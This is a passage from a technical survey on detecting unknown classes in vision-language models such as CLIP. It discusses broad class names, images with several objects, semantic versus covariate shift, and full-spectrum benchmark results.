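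The split is less tidy than the example. Parents have fewer than two classes each on average, so some classes have no sibling on the other side. Separating siblings also doesn't stop near-synonyms from being split. If "laptop" is a known class and "notebook" an unknown one, a system must accept the first and reject the second to be scored as correct. Noda and colleagues rely on ImageNet's labels here, whereas Yang and colleagues spent 26 hours checking theirs.

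### Broad names in practice

Under the definition, a photo of a leopard is a known input whether the list says "feline" or "leopard". Early vision-language models did not treat the two lists alike. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added 820 broader classes to ImageNet's 1,000 and scored each broad class in two ways. They compared the picture with the broad name, then with all the narrower names under it, such as "lion", "tiger" and "leopard", taking the highest of those scores.

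For the larger of the two CLIP models, average precision on the broad classes was 34 with the direct score and 72 with the indirect one. The biggest OpenCLIP model had a similar gap, at 33 and 75. A model trained only on ImageNet-21K, whose labels include many broad classes, had almost no gap (38 and 41), although it was much worse at narrow names. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to captions. People who post a photo of a leopard tend to write "leopard", so web captions give models few examples of "feline". When a user types broad names, a threshold may therefore reject pictures that the names cover.

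Classification with Hierarchical Label Sets (CHiLS), a method from Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, turns the indirect score into a classifier:

1. Replace each name on the list with a set of subclasses, taken from an existing hierarchy or suggested by a language model, GPT-3.
2. Compute softmax shares over all the subclasses together, and separately over the original names.
3. Multiply each subclass's share by the share of its parent, pick the highest product, and return the parent.

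Suppose the list is "dog" and "cat", and the subclass shares are 0.40 for corgi, 0.10 for poodle, 0.45 for Siamese and 0.05 for Persian. Siamese has the largest share, so the answer would be "cat". If the original names score 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", multiplying each subclass share by its parent's score gives 0.28 for corgi and 0.135 for Siamese, and the answer becomes "dog".

The gains depended on where the subclasses came from. On CIFAR20, a collection with 20 broad classes such as "large man-made outdoor things", accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.3% with the collection's own subclasses, but only to 65.0% with GPT-3's suggestions. On the other collections, GPT-3's lists added about two points at most. A real user would also have to guess which subclasses will appear. CHiLS also has no option to reject an input. If a threshold were added, an incomplete list of subclasses could lead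 to wrong rejections, because a dog of an omitted breed might not match any of the names well enough to be accepted.

Models that answer in words have had related problems. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked multiple-choice questions about the same animal at six levels, from the broadest group down to the species. GPT-4o chose the correct species for 64% of the images but got all six levels right for only 43%, so about a third of its correct species answers came with a mistake at a broader level. A model that can identify an anemone fish should also be able to identify it as a vertebrate, though some mistakes are expected with six questions per image and wrong options chosen to be confusing.

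This matters when a model is asked broad questions first and then narrower ones to settle what a name covers. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested such question trees on three models and four image collections. In all 12 combinations, the tree scored between 4 and 65 points lower than showing the model the whole list of classes at once. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 73% to 47% on photos of everyday objects. The procedure never goes back, so one wrong answer near the top rules out the right class. None of the three models is current, so the size of the loss may be out of date, but a newer model following the same procedure would still have no way to undo a wrong answer.

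Mesabah and colleagues also ran a version of CHiLS on the same collections. It gained about one point on traffic signs and lost ten on CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday classes. Their version used broad groups to help choose a narrow class, whereas the original used narrow classes to help choose a broad one. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how CHiLS performs on the task Novack and colleagues designed it for.

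### A zebra filed under "animal"

If the dog went unidentified because the user had not typed "dog", one remedy is to give the system broader names to fall back on. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for object detectors. Its example is a self-driving car that has never learned "zebra". The label "unknown" indicates that something is there, while "animal" also indicates that it may walk into the road, unlike a fallen tree.

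NEST learns its known classes from labelled boxes and uses no text prompts, so it is not an open-vocabulary system. It represents each known class as a region in the detector's feature space, and builds the region for "animal" from the regions of known animals, such as dog and giraffe. It then widens that region to cover unseen kinds of animal. It learns how much to widen it by hiding one known class at a time during training. When "giraffe" is hidden, for instance, the correct label for a giraffe becomes "animal".

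Zhang and colleagues tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with 80 object classes grouped into 12 broader categories. With 60 classes known and 20 unknown, NEST assigned 49.5% of the unknown objects it found to the right category, compared with 45.4% for the best of four earlier methods. The share was about 27% when counting the unknown objects that the detector missed, which is far above chance but well short of what a car would need.

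The available categories also depend on which classes are known. NEST keeps a category only if at least two of its branches contain known classes. When only one kitchen item is known, an unlisted fork goes under "object", which gives the user almost no information.

A graded answer of this kind can be restated as two yes-or-no verdicts. The zebra is unknown relative to the list of classes but known relative to the list of categories. Users of a text-based model could set this up by typing both lists. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar procedure that moves down a tree of classes and can stop early, returning a broad category instead of a wrong narrow one. Older models are weak with broad names, so there is reason to test such a setup before relying on it. Where it works, it gives a better answer for the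 unidentified dog than "poodle" or "none of these".

### Pictures that show more than one thing

The discussion so far has treated each picture as showing one object, but most ImageNet pictures labeled "stretcher" also show people. If only one of those two classes is in the user's vocabulary, whether the picture is unknown depends on what the user wants accepted. Under a literal reading of the definition, the picture is known because it belongs to a listed class.

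MCM, the softmax score described earlier, often fails to accept such pictures, since it uses one embedding for the whole image and the unlisted objects dilute the listed one. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a second score. CLIP's image encoder also produces an embedding for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, so they compute the softmax shares for every cell and take the highest share found anywhere. The combined score is

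GL-MCM = whole-image score + λ × best cell score

where the user chooses the weight λ. A small λ favours pictures that a listed object dominates, and a large one also admits pictures in which it occupies a corner.

The choice of λ can reverse which image is accepted. Suppose, with invented scores, that a small cradle in a cluttered room gets 0.30 for the whole image and 0.50 for its best cell, while a bird that fills the frame gets 0.45 and 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.55 for the cradle and 0.575 for the bird, so a threshold of 0.56 would accept only the bird. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.80 and 0.70, so a threshold of 0.75 would accept only the cradle. Miyai and colleagues found the same reversal with real pictures of a cradle and a jacamar, a tropical bird.

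The test of mixed pictures used COCO images that each contain objects of one listed class and at least one unlisted class, and counted them all as known. FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted, fell from 74% with MCM to 62% with GL-MCM. On a similar set from Pascal VOC, another photo collection, it fell from 39% to 31%. On ImageNet, using the cell score alone gave an FPR95 of 74%, compared with 43% for MCM, probably because a single cell shows too little of a large object.

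These figures measure success at accepting any picture with a listed object somewhere in it. That suits someone searching an archive for stretchers, but not an inspector who lists the permitted items in a bag and wants to hear about anything else, because one permitted item gets the whole picture accepted. Miyai and colleagues let the user adjust how prominent the listed object must be, but at any λ the method only accepts or rejects the whole image, and never reports that it contains both known and unknown things.

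The inspector needs a verdict on each object, which is how Miller and colleagues apply the definition to detectors. Judging objects separately also resolves the diving photo, where the person is a scuba diver and the equipment on their back is an aqualung. The remaining problem is deciding where one object ends. ImageNet has a class "car wheel" as well as classes for several kinds of car. If a user lists only "car wheel", a photo of a car contains a known object inside an unknown one. A detector should accept a box around the wheel and reject a box around the car, even though the car's box also contains the wheel.

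## How a change of class differs from a change of appearance

A photo of a car at night may share few colours with one taken at noon, but both show a car, so both are known inputs if "car" is on the label list. Research on unknown inputs calls a change in which classes appear *semantic shift*, and a change in how images of the same classes look *covariate shift*. The two are easy to tell apart in this example, but harder when a user supplies only class names, because it is then unclear what an image has shifted from.

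### Two definitions and two axes

The usual definitions compare a classifier's training images with the images it receives later. Let X be an image and C its class. P(X) describes how often each image occurs, and P(C | X) gives the probability that a given image has class C. Yang and colleagues define the two shifts as follows:

- **Covariate shift:** P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), but P_test(C | X) = P_train(C | X).
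- **Semantic shift:** the test classes and the training classes have no member in common.

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the right label for any given image does not. If the training set contains no night-time photos, P_train(C | X) is undefined for such a photo, so this definition can't be strictly applied to it. In practice, researchers mean that people would still give the photo the same label.

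Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, begin with a different formula for semantic shift, in which P(C | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. This describes relabelling the same photos, but not the arrival of bicycles in a stream of car photos, because bicycles change P(X) too.

A better account appears later in the same paper. An image's semantic attributes determine its category, while its covariate attributes can vary without changing the category. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of semantic attributes, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of covariate attributes. An image can differ in either way, both or neither, so the two shifts are independent.

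Their example is a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A car by day matches what the system has learned in both class and appearance. A bicycle by day differs only in class, a car at night only in appearance, and a bicycle at night in both. If the label list contains only "car", both bicycles are unknown and both cars are known.

These definitions compare whole collections, but a user has to judge one picture at a time. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) describes a covariate-shifted picture as one that keeps a label from the known classes while the image changes. This fits the definition of an unknown input relative to a vocabulary V, so the class axis requires only V. The appearance axis also requires a reference collection R of images that count as ordinary. The rarer a picture's look is in R, the further along this axis it lies.

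In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of change in appearance. One is a change of style, such as from photo to sketch, and the other is a change in how a camera records a scene, such as lighting, noise or a different sensor. They also propose an alternative definition of semantic and covariate change that doesn't refer to classes. A blurring filter splits each image into a coarse part and the remaining fine detail. A change in the coarse part counts as semantic, and a change in how the detail relates to the coarse part counts as covariate.

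A computer can apply this rule without knowing any class names, which is useful for finding a faulty sensor. But the rule can classify a change of appearance as a change of class, and vice versa. Nightfall darkens the coarse part of a photo, so a car at night would count as a change of class. Two bird species that differ only in fine plumage could count as the same bird with altered detail.

### What the picture has shifted from

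For a classifier that learned its own fixed classes, R is the training set. A system built on CLIP has at least three candidates for R, and the choice between them can change the result for the same picture.

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-shot shift" for tasks whose images differ greatly from those CLIP learned from. On satellite photos of 19 kinds of land use and landmark, CLIP classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 99.8% for a small classifier trained on labelled satellite photos. On textures, the figures were 55.8% and 79.5%. On ImageNet, they were nearly equal, at 67.0% and 69.2%.

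A model's training data is the most relevant reference for predicting where the model will do badly, but it is also the hardest to use, because CLIP's 400 million training images are not open to inspection. They probably include many drawings, in which case a sketch of a dog is not a shift. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues choose their examples because CLIP is known to do poorly on such images, and do not measure how far the images lie from its training data. Some of that weakness may come from the class names, since web captions seldom describe textures.

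The images used to set the threshold are a more practical reference, because the user has them. A threshold that accepts 95% of clean daytime portraits may not accept 95% of night-time snapshots. But CLIP was not trained on these images, so a picture that differs from them is not necessarily harder for CLIP to classify.

A test by Noda and colleagues shows how far the two references can come apart. They used wildlife photos from automatic cameras, where the "shifted" photos came from different camera locations than the training photos, and satellite photos, where the shifted ones came from different years. Without further training, CLIP correctly named 7.6% of the ordinary wildlife photos and 14.7% of the shifted ones. On the satellite photos it named 20.1% and 22.6%. It also separated known from unknown classes better on the shifted photos in both collections. The label "shifted" describes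 a relation to a training set that CLIP never used. (The mix of species may also differ between the two sets, which could explain part of the gap.)

The third candidate is the look that the prompt implies. If the template is "a photo of a dog", a sketch doesn't match the word "photo", and the user can fix the mismatch by typing "a sketch of a dog". However, a class name can also imply an appearance that the template doesn't mention. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports a test with 37 fruit and vegetable names in nine colours, including yellow aubergines and purple lemons. An early CLIP model named 81.0% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 51.3% of the oddly coloured ones. It tended to confuse a yellow aubergine with other yellow things, such as a lemon, so the word "aubergine" seems to have implied purple even though the prompt didn't include that colour.

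Adding attributes to the class names in the prompts raised accuracy to 55.1% on the pictures with odd colours and to 85.6% on the ordinary ones, so the gap of about 30 points did not shrink. Rewording a prompt can therefore change what the text describes without removing the model's bias toward a typical look.

If "dog" is on the list, a sketch of a dog belongs to that class whether or not its appearance is shifted. The sketch may be ordinary relative to CLIP's training data but shifted relative to the photos used to set a threshold. Whether it is shifted relative to the prompt depends on the template. Anyone who reports an error rate "under covariate shift" for such a system should therefore say what the shift is measured against. For a user who relies on a threshold, the most useful reference is the images used to set it, because the user knows the acceptance rate on those images.

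### How the list decides which attributes matter

Wang and colleagues divide attributes into those that determine the category and those that don't, but the division depends on which categories are listed. If the list is "apple" and "lemon", colour is part of appearance, and green and red apples are both known inputs with the label "apple". Replacing "apple" with "green apple" makes colour part of the class, so a red apple becomes unknown.

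When the list is "photo" and "sketch", class and appearance switch roles completely. A photo of a dog and a photo of a cat belong to the same class, and the animal is part of the appearance. An oil painting of the dog is unknown, even though the model may easily recognise the dog. The usual prompt template also stops making sense, because it would produce "a photo of a sketch". With a mixed list such as "dog" and "sketch", a sketch of a dog has two correct labels, a sketch of a cat is known, and a photo of a cat is unknown.

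Yang and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on the classes "dog" and "vehicle" may have learned "animal" instead of "dog". A cat could then count either as a new class or as an animal with an unusual look, which they call a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". To keep such cases out of *ImageNet-OOD*, they replaced each listed class with the broadest WordNet category that still separated it from the other listed classes, and excluded candidates that fell inside any of these categories.

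This caution makes sense for the classifiers they were testing, which learn from pictures sorted into numbered groups. If group 1 contains only dogs and group 2 only vehicles, the training data doesn't determine whether group 1 means dogs, mammals or animals. A user who types "dog" settles the question, because the word doesn't ordinarily cover cats. A cat then belongs to an unlisted class, and a system that accepts it as a dog has made an error, even if its score responds to animals in general. If the user instead types "animal" and "vehicle" and sets the threshold using only pictures of dogs, the same cat belongs to a known class and differs from the reference pictures only in appearance.

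The user's words determine whether a difference is a change of class or a change of appearance. This distinction is only as precise as the words, and many class names don't specify whether they include representations of the thing, such as a drawing of a dog.

### Toys, statues, cartoons and the written word

Suppose "dog" is on the list, and a picture shows a plush dog, a bronze statue of a dog, a cartoon dog or the printed word "dog". Whether the class has changed or only the appearance depends on whether something must be alive, or made of flesh and fur, to count as a dog, and users could reasonably disagree about that.

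| What the picture shows | "Dog" means a real dog in front of the camera | "Dog" means that the subject is a dog, in any medium | "Dog" covers anything with the form of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon dog | Unknown | Known | Known |
| A plush dog | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| A bronze statue of a dog | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| The printed word "dog" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first reading suits a camera that opens a dog flap, and the third suits someone searching an art archive. The second reading separates two cases that are easy to confuse. A cartoon of a dog still depicts a dog, but in a different medium from a photo, while a photo of a dog statue is an ordinary photo of a different object.

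Benchmarks mostly follow the third reading. ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes, includes cartoons, sketches, tattoos and sculptures, and each counts as a member of the class it represents. An error rate on ImageNet-R is therefore informative for the archive but misleading for the dog flap, because a system that correctly rejected every statue would score badly on the benchmark.

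The printed word "dog" is unknown on all three readings because it has none of a dog's visible features. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so it may still wrongly place the printed word close to the name "dog". But if the labels refer to written words, such as "the word dog" and "the word cat", the lettering determines the picture's class, and a change from handwriting to print is only a change of appearance.

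### What trained detectors react to

A score meant to find unlisted classes should fall when the class changes and stay steady when only the appearance changes. Yang and colleagues built *ImageNet-OOD* partly to test this. Their unknown images come from the same source as the ImageNet photos, which keeps differences in appearance small. Many earlier collections drew unknown images from other sources, so a detector could do well by reacting to appearance.

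They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional network architectures trained to classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The simplest detector uses the probability of the top class, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. Among the newer ones, Energy combines the scores of all the classes, ViM adds information from the network's internal features, and ReAct caps unusually large internal values before computing a score.

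The first experiment compared the two kinds of change at equal visual distance:

1. A separate network, which had learned from another photo collection, measured how far each test image lay from its nearest ImageNet photo.
2. Yang and colleagues sorted the images of new classes into 100 groups by this distance, and did the same with ImageNet-R, where the classes are familiar and the style is not.
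3. For each group, they computed how well a detector separated it from ordinary ImageNet photos.

Images further from the training data were easier to detect. At similar distances, though, the newer detectors detected ImageNet-R images more easily than images of new classes. For Energy, ViM and ReAct, regression lines fitted to the two collections differed by more than their margins of error. This comparison depends on distances measured with one network, and another network might place a cartoon further from a photo.

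A single photo of an ostrich, chosen as an illustration, shows the same effect. In the original, the classifier was almost 100% confident in the right answer, and the three newer detectors, Energy, ViM and ReAct, all scored the photo above 99% of the images of new classes. Zooming in did not change the photo's class, and the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence. By that confidence, the zoomed photo still scored above 95.3% of the new-class images, but it scored above only 83.7% of them by Energy and about 61% by ViM and ReAct.

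The effects are largest when altered images of known classes are compared directly with ordinary photos of new ones. With ordinary ImageNet photos as the known images, the top-class probability had an average AUROC of 0.798. When sketches of ImageNet classes replaced those photos, it fell to 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training images fell to 0.263, so in almost three out of four pairs the photo of a new class scored as more familiar than the sketch of a known one.

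Newer methods also lost some of their advantage on *ImageNet-OOD*. On an earlier collection of unknown images, a method called ASH-B had an AUROC 5.5 points higher than the top-class probability did. On *ImageNet-OOD* its AUROC was 0.3 points lower, and no detector beat the top-class probability by as much as one point.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tested networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so its detectors should perform at chance. They did so on images of new classes, but they tended to reject blurred images and accept noisy ones. Part of the detectors' reaction to a change of appearance therefore comes from the network's structure and the statistics of the pixels.

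### Scores computed from names

All of this concerns classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet photos. A CLIP score computed from typed class names could behave differently, because CLIP learned from a much wider range of images and compares each picture with text.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared a trained classifier with CLIP on the same images, using the highest softmax probability as the score. They added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images to the known ImageNet photos. When the unknown images came from NINCO, a collection of classes close to ImageNet's, this lowered the trained classifier's AUROC from 0.777 to 0.639 and CLIP's from 0.751 to 0.662. When the unknown images were photos of plants, AUROC fell by 0.108 for the trained classifier and 0.066 for CLIP. CLIP's falls were roughly a third smaller, but the trained classifier was also a smaller network, so the use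 of class names may not be the only reason for the difference.

Sketches in particular seem to cause less trouble. Adaloglou and colleagues tested a large CLIP model with NegLabel, a method that adds thousands of WordNet words as negative labels. The average AUROC over six collections of unknown images was 0.923 when the known images were ordinary ImageNet photos and 0.931 when they were sketches, though FPR95 rose from 35% to 40%. When the known images were corrupted, for example by blurring, AUROC fell to 0.863 and FPR95 rose to 55%. The trained detectors, by contrast, failed on sketches, although the model, the method and the unknown images also differed.

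Noda and colleagues changed the appearance of the known and unknown images together, so that the change could not reveal which group an image belonged to. When both groups were corrupted, AUROC was more than 20% lower than with ordinary photos for every CLIP-based method they tried. The corruption probably hides the details that distinguish one class from another. The drop can't come from treating strange-looking images as unknown classes, since both groups look equally strange.

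The same fall in AUROC can thus occur because the score treats an unusual look as a sign of an unlisted class, or because the model no longer recognises what the picture shows. The tests on CLIP give clear evidence of the second cause. Yang and colleagues found that trained detectors react more to appearance than to class at matched distance, but the tests on CLIP do not establish that it does the same.

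### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such failures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They divide the usual detectors into those that measure whether a picture's internal features lie far from those of the training images and those that measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither kind measures whether the picture comes from a new class, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores will change this.

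They argue that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs needs to learn only features that differ between the two. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that indicate "dog", the network will classify it as a dog with confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped so heavily with those of cats that a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

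Useful features can also be present but get lost among the others. Li and colleagues restricted a detector to the directions in feature space that best separated known from unknown images, and its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. A real user could not select these directions, because doing so requires having the unknown images in advance, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

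Uncertainty about the label fails for a different reason. A photo that contains objects of several known classes leaves a classifier unsure, although it is a known input. When Li and colleagues compared such photos with the new classes in *ImageNet-OOD*, AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, images of a striped texture that belonged to no known class received the same confidence as ordinary known images.

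The claim about missing features applies least to a score computed from names. CLIP's training captions mention airplanes as well as dogs, so its training encouraged features that separate them, even if the user lists only "dog" and "cat". However, when Li and colleagues tested a very large image model trained on internet-scale data, even a classifier with access to examples of both groups could not fully separate ImageNet from *ImageNet-OOD* using the model's features. An error of a little over 5% remained, so CLIP's embeddings may also lack some of the finest distinctions.

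The claim about irrelevant features applies in part. Cosine similarity uses every dimension of the embedding, including those affected by colour or style, and the yellow aubergine suggests that these can outweigh shape. But a name provides some guidance that a set of training features lacks, because its text embedding reflects what the word is associated with in captions.

The argument about uncertainty applies almost unchanged to MCM, the softmax score described earlier. This example uses the list "dog" and "cat" again, with invented similarities and a temperature of 1. A photo of a dog beside a cat has a similarity of 0.25 to both names, so its MCM score is 0.50, the lowest possible with two names. The wolf from the earlier example scores 0.5125, so any threshold that rejects the wolf also rejects the photo, even though both animals in it are on the list.

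An airplane with similarities of 0.14 to "dog" and 0.08 to "cat" gets an even higher MCM score, about 0.515. The fault differs from the one in a trained cat-and-dog classifier because CLIP's low similarities show that the airplane fits neither name well, but MCM discards this information. A score based on the highest similarity would rank the airplane below the wolf.

The highest similarity has its own weakness as a score, since it can fall when only the appearance changes. Suppose that turning a photo into a sketch lowers its similarity to every name by 0.05. The sketch may drop below the threshold, while its MCM score stays the same because MCM depends only on the differences between similarities. Real changes of appearance seldom lower every similarity equally, and blurring an image may also shrink those differences, which would lower MCM too.

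When the label set is a typed list, the user needs to know whether any listed name applies to the input. Li and colleagues conclude that a method should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That is not quite the right target here, because a night-time photo of a listed car may come from a very different distribution and still be known. CLIP's training comes closer to the user's question than a cat-and-dog classifier's does, but it taught the model to pick the best text in a batch rather than to judge whether a single text applies.

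### What a single score cannot report

Even a score that detects unknown inputs well may not show whether an image was rejected for a change of class or a change of appearance. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images of new classes, such as butterflies, and altered versions of familiar images. The detectors separated most of these from ordinary images. But the groups' scores overlapped heavily, and identifying an image's group from its score was much less accurate.

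If a score gives the same value to some different pictures, as every practical score does, one can construct two different collections of pictures whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of ordinary images. No test that uses only the score can tell the three collections apart. The proof constructs the two collections by making some pictures more common and others with the same score less common, so they need not resemble night-time photos or new species.

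The result does not rule out a single score that finds unlisted classes and ignores appearance, because such a score would only have to separate two groups. The result matters when the user has to decide what to do about a rejected image. If a wolf by day and a dog at night both score 0.505 and the threshold is 0.510, the system rejects both. The user cannot tell from the score whether to add a name to the list, as the wolf requires, or to get a better camera or change the threshold, as the dog requires. Jaziri and colleagues instead take several measurements while a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes noise from the picture step by step. Their method needs a model of what ordinary images look like, so someone must again choose a reference collection.

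## Whether to accept an unusual-looking image of a listed class

Suppose a user's list of classes includes "dog" and "goat", and the system receives two pictures of dogs. One is a clear pencil sketch, and the other is a photo so blurred that the animal could be a goat. Both are known inputs because they show a listed class. But the system also names each picture it accepts, and it is much more likely to name the sketch correctly.

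Whether an image belongs to a listed class depends only on the image and the list, but the chance that the model names it correctly also depends on the model. Much of the disagreement about unusual-looking images comes from using one accept-or-reject decision for both questions. Some researchers would accept every image of a listed class, some would accept only those the model names correctly, and some would reject images that no longer show enough to support an answer. A system could also give separate warnings for unlisted classes and unusual appearance.

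### Accepting every image of a listed class

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced a test in which a detector must reject images of new classes but accept unusual-looking images of familiar ones. Earlier tests mostly left out the unusual-looking images or treated them as unknown. Yang, Zhou and Liu object that this contradicts machine learning's main goal of doing well on data that differ from the training data.

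One of their benchmarks imitates a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its training images come from a single source, the Valencia region of Spain. The system should also accept chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them a medical school in Hannover, and reject bone X-rays and CT scans. A hospital that bought such a system would certainly want it to work with its own machines. (All 375 X-rays from the other two sources show infected patients, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the system can clear a healthy patient elsewhere.)

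Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, defend the same policy for everyday photos. They hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, and give two reasons for accepting it:

- A person sorting dogs and cars would not call an oddly lit dog something new.
- A classifier usually withholds its answer when a detector flags the input, so flagging the dog wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it.

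Human judgement supports the claim that an unusual-looking image still belongs to a listed class. A person wouldn't call a blurred dog a new kind of thing, but might well decline to say what it is. Rejecting such an image wastes the classifier's ability only if the classifier would have named it correctly, and often it wouldn't. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* tests, a standard classifier correctly named 76% of ordinary ImageNet photos, but only 54% of the full set of images that a detector was supposed to accept, which also included altered ones.

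The set of known images contained the ordinary photos, corrupted photos, cartoons and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photos of the same classes. For unknown classes that are hard to tell from the listed ones, the AUROC of the top-class probability fell from 0.760 in the ordinary test to 0.608, and most of the other detectors also lost more than 10%. The unknown images were the same in both tests, so the added known images must score lower than the ordinary photos.

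Those low scores may not all be mistakes. The classifier misnames many of the added images, and a low score is sensible for those if the user cares about reliability. This test penalizes a detector for rejecting a sketch of a dog even when the classifier would have called it a goat.

The score of MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups before comparing them, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training the classifier on randomly altered copies of its images also helped. One such recipe, AugMix, raised the AUROC of a detector called SHE from 0.612 to 0.697 on the test with altered images.

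### Full-spectrum tests of vision-language models

CLIP recognises altered images better than most trained classifiers do, so it might also do well on this test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that CLIP clearly beat a trained classifier of the same design when the unknown images were easy to detect, whether or not the known images included altered ones. The comparison was inconclusive for unknown classes that were harder to detect.

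In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that plain CLIP's scores for altered images of listed classes overlapped heavily with its scores for unknown images. They then adjusted the prompts using 16 images of each listed class and artificial image embeddings, some near the centre of each class and some far from it. The far embeddings trained extra prompts that stand for unknown inputs. They report improvements of 15.26% and 18.88% over earlier methods on the harder unknown classes of two benchmarks. But the method needs labelled images, which someone who has only typed a list doesn't have.

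Noda and colleagues built a different kind of test, ImageNet-FS-X. They applied ImageNet-X's split, which lists half of ImageNet's classes, to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and the corrupted photos, so listed and unlisted classes appear in every style. Wilds-FS-X does the same for the wildlife and satellite photos described earlier. Its wildlife list has 91 animals, and the unknown inputs are photos of 90 other animals and photos with no animal. Its satellite list has 31 randomly chosen kinds of building or land use, and 31 others are unknown.

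The table gives the AUROC of nine CLIP-based methods. Four learn their prompts from a few images of each listed class, and the other five use no such images.

| Method | Images per listed class | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 0.754 | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.529 |
| NegLabel | 0 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
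| EOE | 0 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.627 | 0.555 |
| CLIPN-A | 0 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| CoOp | 16 | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 0.737 | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.576 | 0.563 |
| IDPrompt | 1 | 0.674 | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.514 |

Every method does worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by between 0.037 and 0.073. Noda and colleagues note that the methods that use images of the listed classes lose more, and conclude that learning from ordinary photos biases a method toward the style of those photos. The evidence for this is thin, because the four methods that use such images lose 0.059 on average, the other five lose 0.053, and CLIPN-A, which uses no such images, loses the most.

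The falls also don't show that the methods wrongly reject sketches of listed classes, because the unknown images changed too. In an invented example, a photo of a listed class scores 0.8 and a photo of an unlisted class 0.6, while a sketch of the listed class scores 0.5 and a sketch of the unlisted class 0.3. The AUROC is 1 for the photos alone and for the sketches alone. When all four images are pooled, it is 0.75, because the listed sketch scores below the unlisted photo and only three of the four listed-unlisted pairs are in the right order. A separate threshold for sketches would solve this problem, since the sketches score lower but are still perfectly separated by class. A fall of the same size could also come from a model that can no longer tell the classes apart in sketches, and a separate threshold wouldn't help there.

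Every method is close to guessing on satellite photos. CLIP's accuracy was low on both the reference photos and the photos from other years, which suggests that it never learned these classes well. It did no worse on the photos from other years, so a change of appearance can't be the main reason for the poor results.

In the wildlife results, CoOp was far better than plain CLIP at naming listed animals but slightly worse at detecting unlisted inputs. CoOp learns the wording of its prompts from labelled images, and Noda and colleagues score both systems with the same MCM formula. On photos from familiar camera locations, the share of correct names rose from 7.6% with plain CLIP to 40.8% with CoOp, while the AUROC for telling listed animals from unlisted inputs fell from 0.764 to 0.714.

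Newer methods may do better. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) presents DART, which uses MCM to give provisional labels to the first batch of incoming images. As more images arrive, it tracks the direction in the embedding space that best separates known from unknown. With ImageNet as the list and an unmodified CLIP model, DART's AUROC, averaged over 15 kinds of severe corruption, was 12.12 points higher (on a scale of 100) than that of the best competing method. That average does not include sketches or cartoons. DART also learns from a stream of images, so it is of little use to someone who has only one image to classify.

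### Whether detecting new classes conflicts with tolerating new looks

A full-spectrum detector has to reject images of new classes but accept unusual-looking images of known ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the usual training methods make detectors better at the first task but worse at the second. Many of these methods add images of other classes to the training set and train the classifier to give every known class equal probability on those images. A noisy photo of a known class can resemble the added images, so the classifier becomes less confident about it too.

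They support this with a theorem for detectors that use the top-class probability. In simplified form, it is

error on altered images ≥ C − √2 × √(detection loss − log K) − 2d

K is the number of known classes. The error is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the right class a lower probability. The detection loss is smallest, at log K, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the K classes for every unknown image. The distance d measures how differently classifiers can behave on altered known images and on unknown images, and C is a constant for the given classifiers and images. As training lowers the detection loss toward log K, the square root shrinks and the minimum possible error rises.

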